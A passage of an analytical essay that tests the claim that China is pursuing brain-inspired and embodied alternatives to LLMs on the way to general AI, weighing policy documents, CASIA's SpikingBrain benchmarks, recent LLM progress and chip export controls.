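Hannas and colleagues never compare Chinese and Western spending on alternatives to LLMs. The only investment total they give is the $36 billion or more that venture capitalists put into generative AI in 2023, which they don't break down by country. They quote Chollet's remark that LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". In a note to the Wuhan study, they add that two of them attended government-sponsored AGI meetings in early 2025, one American and one British, where participants discussed only LLMs.

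Those impressions may be accurate, but the team didn't count the Western researchers who work on robots, brain simulation or new learning rules. Their own example of what brain-inspired AI can achieve is AlphaGo, which DeepMind built in London and which beat human champions at the board game Go.

The West's exposure would also depend on how much of its LLM infrastructure and expertise it could reuse for other methods. Data centers can train many kinds of neural network, and engineers can change fields, so a company that bet wrongly on LLMs wouldn't have to start from nothing. It might have more trouble catching up on specialized hardware, such as chips for spiking networks.

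Chang's team compares general AI to solar panels. The Chinese government decided around 2000 to lead that industry, and after years of state support China makes at least 75 percent of the world's panels. The team suggests that investment in routes to general AI other than LLMs may repeat this success.

But solar cells already worked in 2000, and manufacturers mainly had to make them better and cheaper. If a product's cost falls by a fifth each time total output doubles, ten doublings cut it to about 11 percent of the original. Nobody can cut costs this way for a method of reaching general AI that doesn't work yet. Scaling, like the mass production of robots, is more similar to the solar industry, since companies are spending heavily on a method that already gives results.

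### From modeling the brain to learning through a body

Robots became the team's main subject later in 2025. In its studies from 2020 to 2022, the team was more interested in brain research than in any other alternative to LLMs, but by the end of 2025 it was most interested in machines that learn by acting in the world.

The Wuhan study of May 2025, by Hannas and colleagues, describes both the city's platform for large models and a "social simulator" from an institute that Peking University set up there in 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist. Chen Shuo, who runs a laboratory at BIGAI, describes the simulator as a virtual society of millions of people in a realistic 3D setting. The people are software agents with their own modeled values. Planners could, for example, raise the bus fare and see how the agents' travel choices affect traffic. Zhu presented version 1.0 in October 2024 and listed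 monitoring population flows as one of its uses.

The team expects the AI to help govern the city, learn from the people it governs, and so develop into AGI. Zhu lends this some support by calling the simulator "a general-purpose intelligent agent on a social scale", but he and his colleagues mostly describe a tool for forecasting and planning.

The team says a national funding guide confirms state backing for the simulator. The passage they quote is a request for realistic simulations in general and mentions neither Wuhan nor social governance. "Embodied" is also a questionable description of software agents in a virtual city. In a related simulator at Tsinghua University, LLMs control the agents.

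*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, December 2025) takes its definition from two Chinese researchers, Lu Cewu and Wang He. An embodied system perceives and acts through a physical body, and its intelligent behavior comes from interaction with its surroundings. The paper adds that Chinese writers also use the term for simulated bodies. In theory, such systems should hallucinate less because interacting with their surroundings corrects their errors. For example, a robot that is wrong about where a cup is will miss it. They can also keep gathering data for as long as they operate, and one machine can pass on what it learns to the others.

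Official support for embodied AI is recent and explicit. In March 2025 Premier Li Qiang included it in the government's annual work report for the first time, and in October the Party's Central Committee listed it among the technologies to speed up. Beijing Municipal Government's plan for the industry, *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*, describes embodiment as an important technical path to general AI. The plan's targets for 2027 are at least 50 core companies, 50 mass-produced products and 100 large-scale applications, with total output above 10,000 units. These targets measure industrial growth, and the city could meet them all without getting closer to general AI.

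Hannas and colleagues found innovation centers for embodied AI in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hefei, Chengdu and several other cities. The Shanghai company AgiBot has people operate more than 100 robots to produce training data, and eight universities plan to offer a degree in embodied AI. The number of papers on embodied AI by Chinese authors rose from 2023 to a peak in the second quarter of 2025. The numbers are still small, as Tsinghua University published the most with 43 papers in almost four years. The team again did not count papers from other countries.

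Embodied AI is also a poor example of an alternative to large models, because Chinese engineers are building large models into it. In November 2023 the industry ministry called for a humanoid robot "brain" based on large models. Several centers divide a robot's software into a "brain" and a "cerebellum". If someone tells the robot to clear the table, the "brain" breaks the order into steps, such as picking up a cup and carrying it to the sink, and the "cerebellum" works out the movements. The names come from anatomy, but the design is not necessarily based on neuroscience.

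Pu Muming's statements show how far the emphasis has moved toward large models. In 2016 he wanted AI designed on the brain's principles, but in February 2025 he said that an LLM could serve as a robot's brain. Of the 32 panels at China's first two national conferences on embodied AI, in 2024 and 2025, four had large models or generative AI in their titles and one had biology.

The team concedes that embodiment won't automatically lead to AGI, and that much of this research may just make robots more useful. In 2023, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists argued for building general AI on the perceptual and motor abilities of animals. Beijing's city government included embodied AI in its measures that year.

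### The policy advice

In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues urged the US government and research institutions to replace the LLM "monoculture" with support for several approaches, and to use open sources to follow Chinese research. "Pouring billions more into data centers isn't enough," Hannas told Newsweek, as quoted in CSET's *China's Next Level AI Could Overtake US*. In May, the team added that the United States might learn from Wuhan's early use of AI in industry.

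The case for supporting several approaches holds whether or not China does the same. Suppose LLMs have a one in ten chance of stalling, and an early start on the right alternative would then be worth $100 billion. A program certain to find that alternative would be worth up to $10 billion, and one with a one in five chance would be worth up to $2 billion. The team gives no such estimates, and doesn't say which methods the government should fund or how much it should spend.

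Monitoring is easier to justify because it is comparatively cheap and much of the material is public, though few Western analysts can read it. In December, Hannas and colleagues asked the United States and its allies to share the work. They want a system that can process terabytes of Chinese material, test China's claims, and compare its research with research elsewhere. That comparison would also show whether the West depends on LLMs as heavily as they believe.

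## Testing the claim against the systems that China and the West have built

Evidence that China funds brain-inspired research doesn't show that the research will produce a general AI system that competes with LLMs. China could fund it for decades without producing one. Even if it succeeded, Western companies might still have been right to invest in LLMs.

### What China funds

Evidence of state support has strengthened since Chang's team began writing. In January 2025 the science ministry approved a national key laboratory for brain cognition and brain-inspired intelligence, according to the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology's *State Key Laboratory of Brain Cognition and Brain-inspired Intelligence Technology* (2026). The laboratory grew out of an older neuroscience laboratory and includes researchers from CASIA and Shenzhen.

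China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities to 2030, in March 2026. In Euclera's *15th Five Year Plan*, an English translation, the entry on brain science ends with the aim to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". This aim is much closer to Chang's thesis than anything in the 2017 AI plan, which kept general AI and brain-inspired computing in separate entries. But it is only the last item in an entry mostly about brain function and disease. The AI entry in the same list covers chips, software, models, algorithms and data, and doesn't mention the brain.

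General AI comes up again in a chapter on computing power, algorithms and data, where the government encourages work on multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), software agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". In the next sentence, it promotes large language models. The Chinese original, as quoted in the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has "explore" without "actively". Chinese nouns don't mark the plural, so the original could mean one path or several. The technologies listed just before it suggest that officials want several, but brain-inspired AI isn't among them.

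The plan lists embodied AI and brain-computer interfaces as industries of the future, alongside fusion power and quantum technology. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati had expected planners to bet heavily on both. For robots, the government wants shared training sites and humanoid products. It lists diagnosis, rehabilitation and health monitoring as uses for interfaces, but mentions neither general AI nor enhancing healthy minds. This only weakly supports the idea that China treats interfaces as a route to general AI.

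### How CASIA built SpikingBrain

SpikingBrain, a family of models from CASIA, offers a good test of results because it can be run on the same benchmarks as an ordinary LLM. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) presented two versions, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. Xu Bo, CASIA's director, was one of the paper's two senior authors, and its funders included the National Natural Science Foundation and a Beijing city program.

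Both versions of SpikingBrain began as Qwen2.5-7B, an LLM from the Chinese company Alibaba. The CASIA team kept most of its parameters, replaced some of its parts and trained the result on about 150 billion more tokens, which the team notes is less than 2 percent of the data needed to train a comparable model from scratch. But Alibaba had already trained Qwen on 18 trillion tokens, so most of SpikingBrain's knowledge came from ordinary scaling.

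The biggest change was to attention, the step in which an LLM relates each token to earlier ones. A standard model compares every token with all those before it, which takes about n²/2 comparisons for n tokens, or about 500,000 for a text of 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a text of a million. In half its layers, the smaller SpikingBrain compares each token with only about 4,000 earlier ones, which reduces the 500 billion comparisons to about 4 billion. The other layers use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a full record of the earlier tokens.

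A fixed-size summary saves computation but loses detail. Suppose the summary is a pair of numbers. To store a value, the model multiplies it by a two-number key and adds the result to the summary. Storing 5 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under (0, 1) gives (5, 3). To look up a key, the model multiplies it by the summary, number by number, and adds the products, so (1, 0) returns 5. If the model then stores 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8), the summary becomes (11, 11), and looking up (1, 0) returns 11 instead of 5. Real summaries are far larger, but the team acknowledges that linear attention is weak at exact recall.

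Signals are converted to spikes as they pass between layers. The team sets a threshold based on the signals' average size, divides each signal by that threshold and rounds to a whole number. For example, the signals 0.2, −0.9, 0.1 and 2.8 have an average size of 1. With a threshold of half that, they become 0, −2, 0 and 6. The model can then encode 6 in binary, as one pulse worth 4 and another worth 2. A chip designed for spikes would skip the zeros and replace many multiplications with additions.

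SpikingBrain uses a very simplified form of spiking. The team removed the leakage of charge and collapsed the time steps into a single calculation, so the timing of the inputs doesn't matter. On an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), the model just works with rounded numbers. The team also likens linear attention to human memory, but that is an analogy, not a model of a measured brain process. By the standards that Chang and her colleagues set in 2020, little of SpikingBrain is strictly brain-inspired.

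### What SpikingBrain can do

In April 2026 CASIA released a successor with 5 billion parameters. Like its predecessor, it builds on an Alibaba model, in this case Qwen3-4B (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, *SpikingBrain2.0*, 2026). The table compares both generations' percentage scores with those of the matching Qwen models.

| Test | SpikingBrain | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU): 7B model, 2025 | 65.8 | 74.2 |
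| The same: 76B model, 2025 | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| The same: 5B model, 2026 | 69.1 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH): 5B model | 52.3 | 72.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval): 5B model | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024): 5B model | 46.7 | 76.7 |

The 76-billion-parameter model is about ten times the size of the Qwen model it came from, but uses only 12 billion parameters per token. It scored slightly below Qwen on all five tests the team ran. The 2025 scores in the table come from versions with spiking switched off. Switching it on and rounding the model's weights lowered scores by another one or two points on average.

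The 2026 model stays close to Qwen on general knowledge and beats it on a few reasoning tests, but it falls far behind on the hardest mathematics. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, it solved 14 and Qwen solved 23. It had solved 10 before the team trained it further with the same Qwen model as its teacher. The team attributes the gap to a shortage of hard problems in the training data, so more training might narrow it.

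The 2025 model's clearest advantage is speed on very long inputs. With a million tokens, it began its answer 26.5 times sooner than Qwen. At 128,000 tokens, the gain was between 1.4 and 2.8 times. The team extrapolated its headline figure, a hundredfold gain at four million tokens, because it couldn't easily run Qwen on a text that long. These gains come entirely from the changes to attention, not from the spikes.

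The energy savings expected from spikes have so far appeared only in estimates and simulations. In 2025 the team estimated an energy use of 0.034 picojoules, based on an average of 1.13 spikes at 0.03 picojoules per addition, compared with 1.5 picojoules for a standard 16-bit operation. That is almost 98 percent less, or 85 percent less than lower-energy 8-bit arithmetic, assuming ideal hardware. For the 2026 model, they simulated a dedicated circuit that used 46 to 48 percent less power than 8-bit arithmetic. Pan and colleagues say that chips of this kind are not yet widely available.

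The Chinese developers that compete with American companies build LLMs. One of them is Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which Tang Jie founded. It has adapted its models to run on Huawei and Cambricon chips, as Charles Sun of Yale notes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the Five-Year Plan. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, names Z.ai among China's leading laboratories. It also reports accusations that Z.ai and others developed their models by large-scale distillation, or training on another model's outputs. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the best Chinese models are several months or more behind the best American ones. SpikingBrain performs worse than a small model that Alibaba releases for free.

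The CASIA team wanted a more efficient LLM for long texts and small devices, and largely got one. Because the team wasn't trying to build the most capable model, SpikingBrain's scores can't show that brain-inspired AI is a dead end. The result fits Chang's suggestion in 2024 that brain-inspired models and LLMs might one day be combined. But SpikingBrain couldn't have been built without Qwen, an existing LLM, so it isn't an example of a separate route to general AI that could succeed if LLMs failed.

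### LLMs since January 2025

Reasoning was the main issue in the team's critique of January 2025, and Zhu Songchun held that LLMs couldn't reason about mathematics.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the American company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's LLM, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge describes guiding the approach, so Claude didn't work alone, but the proof shows that Zhu's claim about mathematics was wrong.

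The gains aren't limited to mathematics. Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of very hard questions from many disciplines. The best model at the time scored 8 percent. Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 percent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The newer model could use tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

The complaint about hallucination has held up better. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. A month earlier, in results accompanying *Announcing Gemini 4 Carbon*, the firm reported a rate of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Hallucination persists in some of the best models, but developers can evidently reduce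 it a great deal without giving up LLMs.

None of these results answers the objections about physical experience and retraining, and success on proofs and exams doesn't establish the breadth that the team's definition of general AI requires. The team could still be right that LLMs won't reach general AI by themselves.

Much depends on what "by themselves" means. Developers now train LLMs heavily with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and an automatic check rewards its successes. Suppose a model tries to prove a theorem eight times and Lean accepts two of the attempts. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, training then makes the steps in each successful attempt more likely, with a strength of 0.75, and the steps in each failed one less likely, with a strength of 0.25. The model is therefore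 learning from the results of its own actions as well as from what people have written.

Some of the critics had asked for something like this. Huang Tiejun's list of routes to general AI included a body that learns by trial and reward, and Chang's team argued that robots would make fewer errors because contact with the world would correct them. Lean also corrects a model's errors, and the model doesn't need a body. If "scaling LLMs" means only making them bigger and training them on more text, the critics may have been right that it wasn't enough, and the newer systems can't show otherwise.

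But the team's warning was about Western investment, and a broader meaning makes more sense there. The same companies added reinforcement learning and tools to the same kind of network, and ran it in the same kind of data center, without having to start again. The change was also foreseeable in January 2025, since OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to train o1, whose gains the team attributed to a patch. On the evidence up to December 2026, betting on LLMs was not a mistake, though that is little help in deciding whether governments should also fund other methods as insurance.

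### AGI or applications

Several Western analysts doubt that the Chinese government is seeking AGI at all. Brookings describes the government's goal as using AI to improve a wide range of industries and services. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) puts long-term development at the center of China's plans and says that the top leaders haven't made AGI a national target. It adds that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's AI as a promising step toward AGI but probably not a sufficient one. Hannas and Chang report similar skepticism among scientists. They take it as a reason for China to try other routes to AGI, but it could equally be a reason to put AGI off and concentrate on useful products.

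Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, argued in separate op-eds that the United States was too fixated on AGI and praised China for putting AI to practical use. In a 2025 reply for CSET, Hannas and Chang agreed that the American focus on LLMs was too narrow. But they wrote that China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI" and was pursuing AGI and practical uses at the same time. They see no conflict between the two aims, because a factory robot is useful now and also gathers the experience from which, they believe, AGI could develop. They name Zhang Yaqin and Tan Tieniu among the scientists who consider embodied AI the most likely way to reach an early form of AGI.

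The two aims are compatible, which makes the claim hard to test. If every useful robot also counts as a step toward AGI, we can't infer from spending on robots which of the two the government wants.

Part of the dispute is over how to translate 通用人工智能. In their interview with Kuo about myths, Hannas and Chang gave two reasons for equating the term with AGI. Pei Wang, a colleague of the AGI advocate Ben Goertzel, had proposed it for the same idea, and Chinese documents often put "AGI" in parentheses after it. But a translator at CSET chose "general purpose AI", explaining that Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human thinking. The translator refers readers to the 2022 report by Hannas, Chang and colleagues for a fuller discussion. Writers probably use the term both ways, so its appearance in a government plan doesn't show that officials have human-level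 AI in mind.

The Five-Year Plan gives far more space to applications. Martin Chorzempa, writing for DigiChina, counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. Many of these concern "AI+", a program to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Johanna Costigan, in the same collection, notes that the plan mentions general AI only briefly and that the government's work report for 2026 leaves it out. Matthew Johnson had argued in October 2025, in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, that AGI was a top-priority project in the Party's planning system. That description is hard to reconcile with the plan that followed, although the plan does show that general AI is an official research aim.

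Some Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than the state. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the LLM developer DeepSeek, has said he wants to create AGI. According to Sun, the government uses subsidies and purchasing rules to steer companies toward Chinese chips but doesn't tell them which models to build. On this reading, China is seriously trying to reach AGI, but companies are leading the effort and using LLMs to do it.

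### Scarce chips

American export controls have limited China's access to the best AI chips, which could also explain an interest in methods that need less computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A gap that size gives China good reason to want alternatives to scaling, regardless of its views on neuroscience.

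SpikingBrain's history partly supports this. Pan and colleagues wanted to show that they could train large models without chips from the American company Nvidia, and they used hundreds of GPUs from MetaX, a Chinese manufacturer. Training ran for more than two weeks without interruption and used 23.4 percent of the chips' theoretical capacity, compared with 25.8 percent on a similar Nvidia system. Training a large model on Chinese chips may be the project's most useful result for China, and it is unrelated to the model's brain-inspired design.

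But a chip shortage can't explain how China's interest in brain-inspired AI began, because the government approved the China Brain Project in 2016, six years before the main export controls. The shortage has also led to responses that aren't brain-inspired. Kendra Schaefer, writing for DigiChina, finds that the Five-Year Plan responds to the controls mainly by trying to waste less computing power. It calls for a national network that would send work to underused data centers, and for more use of shared cloud services. Chinese LLM companies also compete on efficiency.

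CASIA went back to Nvidia chips for SpikingBrain2.0. Converting both its language model and a version that handles images took fewer than 7,000 GPU-hours, or about nine days on 32 chips. Many university laboratories, in China or elsewhere, could obtain that much computing time.
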